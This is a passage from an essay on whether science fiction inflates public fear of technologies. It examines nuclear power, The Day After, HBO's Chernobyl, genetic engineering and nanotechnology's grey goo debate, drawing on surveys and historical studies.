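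Like the experiment with the list of films, a comparison of heavy and light viewers can't detect an influence that both groups share. One Budapest student had never seen *Terminator* but said it had influenced him, and another knew about robot takeovers from friends and internet jokes.

Comparing countries with different traditions of science fiction could help. Pintér describes a study by Curran and colleagues (2020) of how American and Chinese newspapers covered the 2016 match in which the AI system AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go. The Chinese press was less inclined to present AlphaGo as a threat, which the researchers attribute partly to China's lack of a tradition of apocalyptic stories about AI. But the two countries' newspapers operate under very different political conditions, and the study measured what journalists wrote, not how likely their readers thought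 a catastrophe was.

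## Nuclear power as a historical comparison

Researchers can compare fears of nuclear technology with what later happened more fully than they can yet do for fears of an AI catastrophe. Novelists wrote about atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one, and since then there have been two atomic attacks, several serious reactor accidents and many opinion polls. Researchers can therefore ask whether public fear followed the stories or the events.

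### Stories that came before the technology

In 1902 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy discovered that some atoms break down spontaneously and turn into other elements. They concluded that matter is an enormous store of energy. Literary Hub's *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb* reports that Soddy told the public that whoever tapped this energy could make the world a "smiling Garden of Eden" or destroy the Earth. H. G. Wells dedicated his 1914 novel *The World Set Free* to Soddy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *H.G. Wells, "The World Set Free"* reprints a passage in which a character imagines a man holding enough energy in his hand to light a city for a year or fight a fleet of battleships. The review in Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) traced the novel's atomic bomb to one of Soddy's books.

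Wells was passing on a scientist's opinion, so a reader in 1914 could reasonably have come to think atomic weapons a little more likely.

The historian Spencer Weart begins *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012) with four images that circulated before physicists discovered nuclear fission: the white city, the destroyed planet, the transforming ray and the monstrous creature. The examples in his lecture slides, *Death Rays*, include the film *Things to Come* (1936) and *The Doomsday Men* (1938), with its threat to peel the skin off the Earth like an orange. Crease's *Nuclear fear revisited* describes Weart's finding that nuclear disaster stories closely resemble tales from before modern technology, in which arrogant people pry into nature's secrets and release powers they can't control.

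After the war, filmmakers attached these images to radiation. Atomic tests produced giant ants in *Them!* (1954), and fallout killed the last survivors of a nuclear war in *On the Beach* (1959). Weart calls nuclear imagery "one of the most powerful complexes of images ever created outside of religions" (quoted in Gordin's 2012 review of the book).

It is hard to attribute nuclear fear to the stories alone, because the destroyed planet and the mad scientist were already familiar when many people still thought of radiation as a marvel. Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, another review, describes the later change as one from "Gee Whiz!" to "OH NO!". Hiroshima came between the two, so the bomb may have given people a reason to be afraid, and they may then have pictured the danger using images from the old stories.

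A history of images can show what people saw, but not how likely they thought an accident was. In *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, Overpeck (2012) complains that studies of nuclear films generally don't examine what audiences thought. He cites a scholar who admitted it was unclear whether early nuclear films worked as propaganda but still asserted that they "must have had an effect on the audience".

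### Dread, unfamiliarity and ranked risk

In the 1970s the risk researcher Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of Americans to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. As *Rating the Risks* explains, participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item 20 times as risky would get 200. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while members of the Active Club ranked it eighth. Experts considered nuclear power much less risky than these groups did, and surgery and X-rays more risky.

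The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while the other groups' scores followed it only moderately. To find out what else mattered, the researchers had participants rate each item on nine characteristics. Participants rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scale on all the undesirable characteristics. They saw its risks as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and likely to be fatal, and they dreaded them. The nine characteristics reduced to two dimensions, which Slovic's 1987 account of this work describes as dread and unfamiliarity.

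These rankings don't show that the public had the probability of an accident wrong. Suppose two people agree that a country's reactors have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year. One expects such an accident to kill 100 people and the other expects it to kill 100,000. The first should expect an average of 0.01 deaths a year and the second should expect 10. The second person could sensibly call nuclear power 1,000 times as risky, although both gave the accident the same probability. Two people could also agree on both the probability and the death toll and still rate the risk differently because one objects more strongly to dangers she didn't choose.

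Slovic and his colleagues found that much of the disagreement was about the size of a disaster. They asked participants how many people each technology would kill in an average year, and how many times higher the figure would be in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of participants expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it happening in the following year were about 2,000,000 to 1. The researchers concluded that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death rate.

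This comparison makes the public look somewhat more mistaken than it was. The count of prompt deaths excludes later cancers, which participants may have included. Participants also had to assume a disastrous year, so their answers don't estimate how likely one was. Still, if people pictured a reactor accident as an atomic explosion, they would have expected far too many deaths. A film could encourage that confusion, but so could news footage of Hiroshima.

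According to *The perception gap* (2012), the public sees nuclear power and nuclear waste as riskier than most radiation experts do, but sees medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, as less risky. If monster films had taught audiences to fear radiation in general, X-rays should frighten them too. The article attributes the difference to trust in the people who manage a technology and to the technology's direct benefits to the individual. The rankings also fit Bostrom's good-story bias, since a gas seeping into a basement doesn't make a good story.

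### *The China Syndrome* and Three Mile Island

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant, opened in March 1979. Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the film became associated with the protests that followed.

Comparing polls from before and after that month cannot separate the effects of the film from those of the accident. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not help either, because people who were already worried about reactors had the strongest reason to see the film. The film may also have changed how people understood the accident, by giving them a clear picture of events that engineers were struggling to follow.

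The accident, unlike the film, was strong evidence about reactor safety. Suppose a country's reactors have run for a combined 500 years, and someone is unsure whether serious accidents happen once every 1,000 reactor-years or once every 100,000. If accidents occur at random, the chance of at least one by now is about 39% at the higher rate and 0.5% at the lower. An accident would favor the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of almost 80. A person who became much more worried about reactors in April 1979 might have been responding correctly to the news, whether or not she had seen the film in March.

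### Before and after *The Day After*

Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, had the idea for a television drama about nuclear war after seeing *The China Syndrome*. ABC broadcast the drama, *The Day After*, on November 20, 1983, and about 100 million people watched its depiction of a nuclear attack and the aftermath for people in and around Kansas. Although the film was about weapons, not power stations, it is a better test of fiction's influence than *The China Syndrome* because no real nuclear attack followed it.

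Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film *The Day After* would win support for their cause, and conservatives feared it would cause panic. Some psychiatrists advised against watching it alone. Overpeck reports that the hotlines set up for distressed viewers received few calls.

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the many studies of the broadcast. For several weeks afterward, people thought about nuclear war more often. They became more pessimistic about food, shelter, medical care and their own chances of surviving a war, and some became more worried. But Fiske reports essentially no effect on how likely they thought a war was, or on their views of arms control and defense spending. Estimates of the likelihood of war had room to rise, since in earlier local surveys Pittsburgh residents had put the chance of nuclear war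 in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and Chicago residents at one in two.

Some of the studies were carefully designed. Crossen, Smith and colleagues' *Before and after the day after* (1986) surveyed random national samples by telephone before and after the film on the same evening, which left little time for other news to interfere. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or armaments. The only surprising change was in President Reagan's favor.

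Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, disagree with Fiske about probability. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterward. They report that estimates of the probability of nuclear war changed, along with other measures, but their abstract doesn't give the direction. Many of the changes also occurred among people who had not watched, and the researchers attribute part of the film's impact to the publicity around it. Fiske cited their earlier reports but wrote before this paper appeared.

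Other results are also hard to attribute to the film. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) tested 63 undergraduates before and after they watched the film, and gave questionnaires to 316 students who hadn't seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterward. Non-viewers became more favorable toward nuclear warfare, which might reflect the public discussion of the film. Overpeck cites a poll, reported in Time magazine, which found that people thought war was less likely after watching. That could be deflation, but Secretary of State George Shultz may also have reassured viewers when he defended the government's policy of deterrence in a live interview that ABC aired after the film.

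*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) looked for longer trends in national polls. The average share of respondents who thought nuclear war was likely or inevitable peaked at about 40% in 1982, a year before the film, and was slightly lower in 1983. These averages are rough because they combine questions about the next few years with questions about whether war would ever happen. Pollsters also asked one question about worry several times in the same words, which allows a cleaner comparison. The share of people who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51% in June 1983 to 59% in late September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In early December, after the film, it was 60%.

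| Source | Evidence | What changed | Perceived likelihood of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiske | Review of dozens of studies | Attention, images of war, some worry | Essentially no change |
| Crossen and colleagues | National samples on the same evening | Reaction in Reagan's favor | Views of nuclear war not transformed |
| Schofield and Pavelchak | Same households before and after | Attention, feelings, expected survival, intentions | Changed; direction not given in the abstract |
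| Time, in Overpeck | Poll after the broadcast | More support for Reagan's nuclear policies | Lower |
| Powell | Pooled national polls | "A lot" of worry: 59% in September, 60% in December | No clear change |

Most of this evidence counts against a simple version of the inflation hypothesis. In Carroll's experiment, students who briefly imagined Jimmy Carter winning an election rated his chances higher. *The Day After* showed a vast audience far more detailed images, yet most studies found no rise in the perceived likelihood of war, possibly because the film dwelt on what a war would do to people rather than how one might begin. Americans in 1983 had also been picturing nuclear war for decades, so one more film may have added little.

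A film can still raise a person's estimate of her own risk without changing how likely she thinks a war is. Suppose she gives a one-third chance to a nuclear war in her lifetime, and a 30% chance to surviving it. Her estimated chance of dying in a nuclear war is

1/3 × 0.7 ≈ 23%

If the film lowers her estimate of survival to 10%, that figure rises to 30%. This increase is not necessarily an exaggeration, because viewers who became more pessimistic about survival may have moved closer to what scientists then believed. Newspapers reported at the time that the film had understated the horrors, partly because it left out "nuclear winter", a newly published theory that smoke and dust would block sunlight and kill crops.

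### The 2019 *Chernobyl* series

In 2019, HBO dramatized the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in a five-part series. Days before the first episode, KPBS (2019) predicted that the series would "no doubt enhance" Americans' fear of reactors. After it ended, Davies (2019) warned in Physics World that it repeated myths and exaggerations about the effects of radiation. Its producer, Craig Mazin, disputed that it was an attack on nuclear energy. In a tweet quoted by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he wrote that the lesson was the danger of lying, arrogance and suppressing criticism.

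A viewer of *Chernobyl* could accept Mazin's lesson and still pick up a false belief about radiation, as readers did in the experiments on planted facts. Viewers had more reason than those readers to trust the details, because the accident was real.

The series attracted attention. The Moscow Times (2019) reported in June that Google searches for Chernobyl had jumped sharply and that a tour company expected twice as many visitors as the year before. A search found no study that measured people's probability estimates before and after the series, though one may exist.

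The nearest evidence is a Levada Center poll of 1,608 Russians, reported in The Moscow Times' *Russians Fear Chernobyl Repeat Hits Record Low, Poll Says* (2019). Only 30% thought a second Chernobyl could happen in the coming years, down from 69% in 2000. Karina Pipiya, a sociologist at Levada, said that the generation that remembered the accident was disappearing, and that younger people had grown up with a glamorized version in games, television series and memes. If she is right about younger people, fiction may have made the danger seem less real. But Russia had also gone another 19 years without a comparable accident, which was a good reason to lower an estimate. We can't tell from the poll how much each cause contributed, and the interval is too long to measure the effect of one series.

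### Feared harm, actual harm and opinion today

Closing reactors can also cause deaths if power stations burn more fuel to replace them. In his slides, Weart estimates that air pollution had caused about 30,000 premature deaths because Japan and Germany replaced reactors shut down after the 2011 Fukushima accident with coal and gas. That is about nine times the number of prompt deaths in the Reactor Safety Study's worst credible accident. The figures measure different things, since one covers years of pollution and the other excludes later cancers, but the size of the gap suggests that fear of a dramatic danger can lead countries to accept a larger, less dramatic one. Weart has a stake in this argument, as he said in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Spencer Weart* that nuclear fear concerns him mainly because it slows the development of low-carbon power.

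A death toll lower than people feared doesn't prove that their probabilities were too high. If someone correctly estimated a 10% chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by now, there would still be a 90% chance that none had happened. The older surveys mostly recorded ratings of risk rather than probabilities, so they can't show how well calibrated people were.

In a 2024 survey across the European Union, 56% of respondents expected nuclear energy to have a positive effect on their way of life over the next 20 years, and 35% expected a negative one, according to *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*, a page from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Decades of frightening films have not prevented a majority from viewing the technology favorably, although the question measured attitudes, not the perceived chance of an accident.

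### The bomb, accidents and distrust

Other explanations for nuclear fear have support that doesn't depend on which films people watched. The first atomic bombs killed enormous numbers of people, and governments went on to build thousands more. Post-war radiation films were partly a response to these events. The bomb could also have inflated fears of power stations without fiction. A reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, so anyone who used Hiroshima as a precedent for a reactor accident was relying on a real event from the wrong reference class.

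Real accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima gave people better evidence that reactors could fail badly. Pipiya says that Chernobyl caused real fear in the generation that lived through it.

Distrust of operators would explain why people accept an X-ray from a doctor but worry about a power station that emits far less radiation in normal use. Distrust can also be reasonable when officials hide failures, as Soviet officials did in 1986. Weart thinks authorities should admit what they don't know and never claim that nuclear energy is completely safe. If distrust is the main cause, correcting the science in a film will do little to change people's minds.

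These causes also strengthen one another, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. Suppose a film alone would raise people's average estimate of the probability of an accident by one percentage point, a real accident alone would raise it by five, and the two together would raise it by nine. The extra three points appear only when people experience both, so nobody can assign them to either one alone. *The China Syndrome* and Three Mile Island may have reinforced each other in this way.

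Any percentage for fiction's share of nuclear fear would therefore be a guess. The 1983 surveys support a clear but temporary effect on how much people thought about nuclear war, and an effect on how they pictured it. A single film's effect on how probable people thought nuclear war was is best estimated as close to zero, though Schofield and Pavelchak's result is the main reason to doubt that estimate. Decades of stories could have had a larger effect, but everyone surveyed had grown up with both the stories and the bomb, so the surveys can't separate their effects.

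## Genetic engineering and nanotechnology as historical comparisons

Americans who feared nuclear power could point to Hiroshima as well as to films. Genetic engineering and nanotechnology had caused no comparable disaster, so stories are a more plausible source of any exaggerated fear. Michael Crichton wrote well-known thrillers about both. *Jurassic Park* reached a huge audience, while his nanotechnology novel, *Prey*, reached a much smaller one, which allows some comparison of how fear varies with exposure to fiction.

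### From *The Andromeda Strain* to Asilomar

In Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain* (1969), a satellite brings a microbe to Earth that kills nearly everyone in a small Arizona town. A few years later, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Critics of the research used "Andromeda strain" as shorthand for an unstoppable germ that escapes from a laboratory.

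The biologists' own worries began with particular experiments. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked whether escaped bacteria might carry the virus's genes into people. In 1974 Berg and others called for a pause in some experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume them.

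The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that required some experiments to use bacteria so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could survive or pass on the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. The scientists worried about bacteria that made toxins, resisted antibiotics or carried tumor genes. Crichton's alien microbe shared little with these bacteria except that it was small and hard to contain.

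Fiction was more visible in the politics. When Harvard planned a laboratory for the research in 1976, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, invoked Frankenstein, and the city halted the riskier experiments. The reference may have helped to start the inquiry that followed, but it didn't decide the result. A review board of local residents heard months of evidence and recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards.

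Later experiments lowered scientists' estimates of the risk. In 1979, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the kind of bacteria discussed at Asilomar, but the mouse experiment is better evidence that the early fears were exaggerated, because the precautions might explain the lack of outbreaks.

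### "Frankenfood", dinosaurs and designer babies

Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, coined "Frankenfood" in a letter to The New York Times in June 1992, shortly after the US Food and Drug Administration decided not to require special review of most engineered crops. The film of *Jurassic Park*, in which recreated dinosaurs break out of a theme park, opened a year later.

Some scientists think *Jurassic Park* did lasting damage to public perception of genetic engineering. In a critique of *Prey* on Nanotechnology Now, the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix repeated a geneticist friend's remark that the film had set perception back by a decade. This is one person's impression, reported secondhand, and it fits poorly with British sales of a genetically modified food. From 1996, two British supermarket chains sold tomato purée made from genetically modified tomatoes and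 labelled as such. It sold well until the second half of 1998, when a scientist's televised claims about rats fed on modified potatoes set off a national controversy. The purée was cheaper than the ordinary kind, which may have outweighed small worries about the technology, so the film may still have had some effect. But the timing suggests that the news coverage mattered more.

The effect of the word "Frankenfood" is hard to measure for a similar reason. The word spread along with the controversy, so people who heard it most often had usually heard the arguments against the crops too. Researchers could isolate its effect by asking one group about "Frankenfood" and another about "genetically modified food". Young and Carpenter ran a similar test of the label "killer robots" and found that it made no clear difference.

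Whatever the cause, public fear of these foods went well beyond the evidence. In 2015 the Pew Research Center reported that 37% of American adults thought genetically modified foods were generally safe to eat, compared with 88% of the members of a large scientific association. The following year a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than foods from conventional ones. Pew did not ask for probabilities, and people who answered "unsafe" may partly have been expressing distrust of the companies involved, as participants in the British focus groups did when they objected to GM crops.

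The problems that did occur were not dramatic enough to make good films. In the 1990s, tests showed that a soybean containing a Brazil nut gene would trigger nut allergies, and its developer abandoned the soybean. Weeds that resist herbicides became a serious nuisance for farmers. In Oregon, a gene from an engineered grass spread from test fields into wild grasses.

The danger in *Gattaca* (1997) is discrimination rather than an accident. Parents choose the best of their embryos, and employers shut out people who were conceived naturally. Real events have moved some way towards this. Companies now sell tests that rank embryos by predicted traits, and in 2008 the United States banned genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers. Someone who thought genetic discrimination was likely after watching *Gattaca* may therefore have been nearly right, though the film gave little evidence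 for it. We can't tell from the gene-editing survey how often this happened, because it treated science fiction as a single category.

| Story | Danger in the story | Related hazard that scientists or lawmakers took up | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Andromeda Strain* | An alien microbe kills a town | Laboratory bacteria with genes for toxins, drug resistance or tumors | No outbreak traced to such bacteria |
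| *Jurassic Park* | Dinosaurs escape and kill people | Crops that cause allergies or pass genes to wild plants | An allergen caught before sale; a gene found in wild grasses |
| *Gattaca* | Employers reject people with inferior genes | Misuse of genetic tests by insurers and employers | A partial legal ban in the United States; embryo ranking on sale |

### How grey goo went from a warning to a novel

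In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines too small to see that would build objects by putting molecules in place one at a time. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build a copy of itself. Drexler imagined one that took 1,000 seconds to do so. The two machines would then make two more, the four would make four more, and after ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be

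2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

If self-replicating machines could feed on living things, they might consume the biosphere, a scenario people came to call "grey goo". *Engines of Creation* warned that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers" (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

The doubling is correct, but it assumes that every copy works and finds enough material and energy to make the next one. It doesn't show whether anyone could build the first machine. A reader impressed by the 69 billion could easily overlook the earlier steps, as Yudkowsky says people do when a film shows them a finished scenario.

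Grey goo began as a warning in Drexler's non-fiction book, and novelists took it up afterwards. The physicist Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, remarks that the book itself arguably recycled themes already common in fiction. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a wider public in his Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The novel *Prey*, published two years later, describes a swarm of self-copying particles that escapes from a desert factory and hunts people.

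Christianity Today's *Let Us Prey* (2003), a review of the novel, notes that Crichton wrote an introduction setting out his sincere concern about self-replicating technology. Joy's essay and Crichton's introduction make arguments that a reader can check. The novel's plot adds nothing to those arguments and contains errors. Phoenix complained of a passage that describes glass as full of holes at the molecular level, so that atoms pass through it. Readers in the experiments on planted facts picked up this kind of detail.

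By 2004, experts were lowering their estimates. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, gave priority to research on how nanoparticles (tiny particles of ordinary materials) affect health and the environment. The report found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-copying machines of the kind Drexler described were possible. According to Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist on the working group, the physicists could deal with grey goo "from first principles", but he and his colleagues had to think much harder about nanoparticles.

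Phoenix and Drexler published their own revision that June. University of Toronto Magazine reported their argument that natural materials are too chemically varied for any one machine to feed on everything. Digesting a dandelion, for example, would take different equipment from digesting a lion. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) explained their main point, that a factory made of fixed molecular machinery would be simpler and more efficient than a cloud of free-roaming replicators, so nobody would need to build anything that could get out of control.

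The magazine wrote that Drexler had consigned grey goo to myth, which slightly overstated his change of view. He still thought the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators, though no one could build them with the tools of the time. In his revised view, an accident is much less likely, because an engineer would have to add dangerous abilities that the job did not require. This is less of a reason to rule out someone adding them on purpose. Christine Peterson, who ran the institute she and Drexler had founded, said deliberate abuse was a far bigger issue than nanobots run amok.

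### What the public knew and feared

In 2006, Patrick McCray, a historian of technology, was surprised to learn that his father had heard of nanotechnology. In a survey that year, 42% of Americans had heard nothing about it and another 27% had heard only a little. McCray (2013) explains in *Let Us Prey* that his father had once borrowed McCray's copy of the novel *Prey*. If many people had learned of nanotechnology this way, its reputation should have suffered. A researcher did find a spike in media attention after the novel appeared, according to the blog NanoBot (2005).

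The political scientist Michael Cobb and the communication researcher Jane Macoubrie tested the idea in a 2004 telephone survey of 1,536 Americans. Only 8% had read or talked about *Prey*, and they did not clearly differ from other respondents in how they weighed nanotechnology's risks against its benefits (summarized in Flagg, 2005, *Nanotechnology and the Public*).

That is a weaker finding than it sounds, because 8% of the sample is only about 123 people. In a simple comparison of percentages near 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of about nine points between a group that small and the rest. An effect of five points would probably have gone unnoticed. Even so, the novel could not have moved national opinion much. If it had made its audience ten points more fearful, the average for the whole country would have risen by

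0.08 × 10 = 0.8 points

Cobb and Macoubrie also asked which of five risks was most important to avoid. Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) gives the answers.

| Risk most important to avoid | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy through surveillance | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Nanoparticles building up in the body | 19% |
| Economic disruption and job losses | 14% |
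| Uncontrolled spread of self-replicating nanobots | 12% |

Respondents chose nanobots, the most cinematic danger, least often. Choosing a risk to avoid differs from estimating its probability, however, and some respondents may have thought nanobots catastrophic but too unlikely to choose. Flagg describes a separate survey of 706 Americans in which 16% agreed that nanotechnology "may lead to" the uncontrollable spread of tiny self-replicating robots, but a person could agree with that while thinking the chance was one in a million.

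Flagg reviewed 20 documents and found no meaningful link between fiction and opinion in any of them. One researcher looked at which books Amazon's customers bought together and found that readers of popular books on nanotechnology did not tend to buy novels about it, or vice versa. In an internet survey of 3,909 volunteers conducted before *Prey* was published, fewer than one in ten agreed that new technologies such as nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Neither sample represents the public, since one consists of book buyers and the other of volunteers. But the representative surveys also generally found more hope than fear.

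Prince Charles probably did not get his fears about nanotechnology from the novel *Prey*, though he is the most famous person said to have done so. *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies* (Prost, 2004), a note from the French embassy in London, stated that he had raised the possibility of grey goo under the novel's influence. Charles had written in The Independent on Sunday that July that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet, an idea he thought belonged in science fiction. He was worried about unforeseen harm of the kind thalidomide had caused. Newspapers had introduced the term "grey goo", so anyone using headlines to measure the influence of fiction would have wrongly included him.

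### Values and the reaction to new information

Polls at the time showed that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more. According to the "familiarity hypothesis", support would therefore grow as the public learned about it. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues tested this on about 1,850 Americans and published the results as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). Some participants read balanced information about risks and benefits, and others did not.

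Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) reports that the information divided readers by their values. Compared with similar people who had read nothing, readers with individualistic and hierarchical values came to see the benefits as larger than the risks, while readers with egalitarian and communitarian values came to see the risks as larger. People with egalitarian and communitarian values tend to blame industry for inequality and environmental damage, so a new industrial technology may have fitted what they already believed.

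The experiment also explains why polls link familiarity with nanotechnology to favorable views of it. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) concludes that familiarity does not cause the favorable views. Individualistic people are more inclined both to like new technology and to read about it. Surveys of science fiction fans have the same problem, since the traits that draw people to the genre may also shape their views of technology.

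Kahan and colleagues used factual text, but *Prey* could plausibly divide readers in the same way. In the novel, a company in financial trouble cuts corners and is partly to blame for the disaster. An egalitarian reader might raise their estimate of the danger, while an individualist might dismiss the book as an attack on business and lower theirs. The two changes would cancel out in an average, producing the result Cobb and Macoubrie found. Nobody can check this from the published summary, which does not break down the 8% by their values.

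### Did the field reject Drexler because he sounded like science fiction?

Governments began to spend heavily on nanotechnology around 2000, but mostly on chemistry and new materials rather than assemblers. Drexler's supporters claim that leaders of the field dismissed his ideas to protect this funding. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, says that the chemist Richard Smalley called assemblers impossible because he feared that Joy's warnings threatened government funding.

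Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, gave technical reasons. He first argued that an assembler would need fingers to hold atoms, and that these would be too fat for the space available and too sticky to let the atoms go. In an exchange of letters published by Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules so that they reacted, as enzymes do. Smalley replied that known enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon. A dry machine, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that no one had discovered, and pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction. Drexler thought that precise positioning would prevent most wrong reactions, and cited his own calculations.

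None of these objections depends on whether assemblers appear in novels, and Smalley had made the main ones in Scientific American in September 2001, more than a year before *Prey*. But Baum reports that Smalley's objections were not only scientific, and that he believed speculation about the dangers threatened public support. Smalley's last letter to Drexler supports this. He had read the 30 best essays from a competition for Houston-area students on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of those students were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children", he wrote. Thirty prize essays by young enthusiasts are a poor guide to what children in general believed, but they evidently affected Smalley.

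The evidence of distancing is better in Washington. The New Atlantis described in 2004 how a bill to fund nanotechnology lost a provision for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible. The final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted that it had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president called the ideas of Drexler and his supporters "comic relief". The lobbying delayed an assessment until 2006, when a National Research Council committee examined molecular manufacturing and concluded that no one could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do.

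Drexler's critics used his work's resemblance to fiction against him. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, cites a 1996 article in which Gary Stix of Scientific American compared Drexler's writing to the romances of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. But López also compares Drexler's book with a volume edited by two promoters of the official American program, and finds that both use the narrative techniques of science fiction to link modest present abilities to an astonishing future. One congressman speaking on the 2003 bill looked forward to "an age of self-replication". The field's leaders seem to have tolerated science fiction that helped raise money, while objecting to the kind that frightened people.

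Jones thinks the story of visionaries pushed aside by cautious scientists is too simple. Nanotechnology was a label for many existing fields, each with its own aims, and most of their members had never planned to build assemblers. He adds that Drexler did not come from any of the relevant scientific communities, and that few scientists had examined his technical work in detail. The last point matters most for judging probabilities, because scientists who decline to read a proposal, whatever their reasons, have no new evidence against it.

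There is fairly good evidence that some of the field's leaders avoided Drexler's ideas because of how they would look to the public. There is much less evidence that scientists thought assemblers were impossible because they sounded like fiction. Smalley's arguments were chemical, and he might have made them about a proposal that didn't sound like fiction. His motives also don't show whether those arguments are correct.

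### Comparing the two cases

| | Genetic engineering | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| How widely people knew the story | Very widely; *Jurassic Park* was the highest-grossing film of its time | 8% of Americans had read or discussed *Prey* |
| Did public fear follow? | Yes, about food, most visibly after controversies in the news | Little; most surveys found more hope than fear |
| Did the feared event happen? | No monsters or engineered plague; some genetic selection of embryos | No; nobody has built a self-copying assembler |
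| Did fiction draw attention from duller hazards? | Little sign of it; regulators tested for allergens | Some experts say so, but the public ranked particles above nanobots |

The first two rows fit the inflation hypothesis, since the technology with the famous film also became the more feared one. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and these differ in other ways. People eat modified food, which makes its risks personal. They had also heard more about it, and few people fear a technology they have never heard of, even if there are films about it. In 2005, 66% of Americans called themselves at least somewhat familiar with genetically modified food, compared with 42% for nanotechnology, even after an interviewer had defined nanotechnology for them.

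The last row has drawn the most argument. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo diverted attention from serious issues. Christianity Today's reviewer thought the blunders in *Prey* did a different kind of harm by leading many nanotechnologists to dismiss the book outright and miss its legitimate concerns. This is the deflation hypothesis applied to experts, although a reviewer's impression is weak evidence for it.

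The less dramatic hazard was real enough to deserve study. The Royal Society's working group had compared carbon nanotubes, which are long and thin, to asbestos fibers. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected long nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw inflammation and scarring like that caused by asbestos. Yet Andrew Maynard of the Woodrow Wilson Center wrote that research on the dangers of nanotubes had lagged, in *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), the Responsible Nano Forum's collection of reflections on the working group's report. He mentioned that *Prey* had sent the nanotechnology community "into a tizzy", but he blamed the lag on funders who had disregarded the report's advice. He also pointed to 45 sites where people were releasing nanoparticles to clean up soil and water, against the report's recommendation.

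Fiction may even have helped draw attention to particles. Seaton recalled that when the working group was sitting, grey goo was in the headlines and campaigners were calling for a halt to the technology. Without that alarm, the government might have felt less need for the report that raised the issue. Seaton considered the risk to public health small compared with pandemics or air pollution, so he did not think funders had been foolish to give it lower priority. As of 2009, neither he nor Maynard knew of anyone harmed by engineered nanomaterials. The American public had not overlooked the issue either. *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2005) summarizes a 2005 study by Macoubrie in which people worried about the lack of research into long-term effects on health and the environment.

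### Mirror bacteria, a hazard without a famous film

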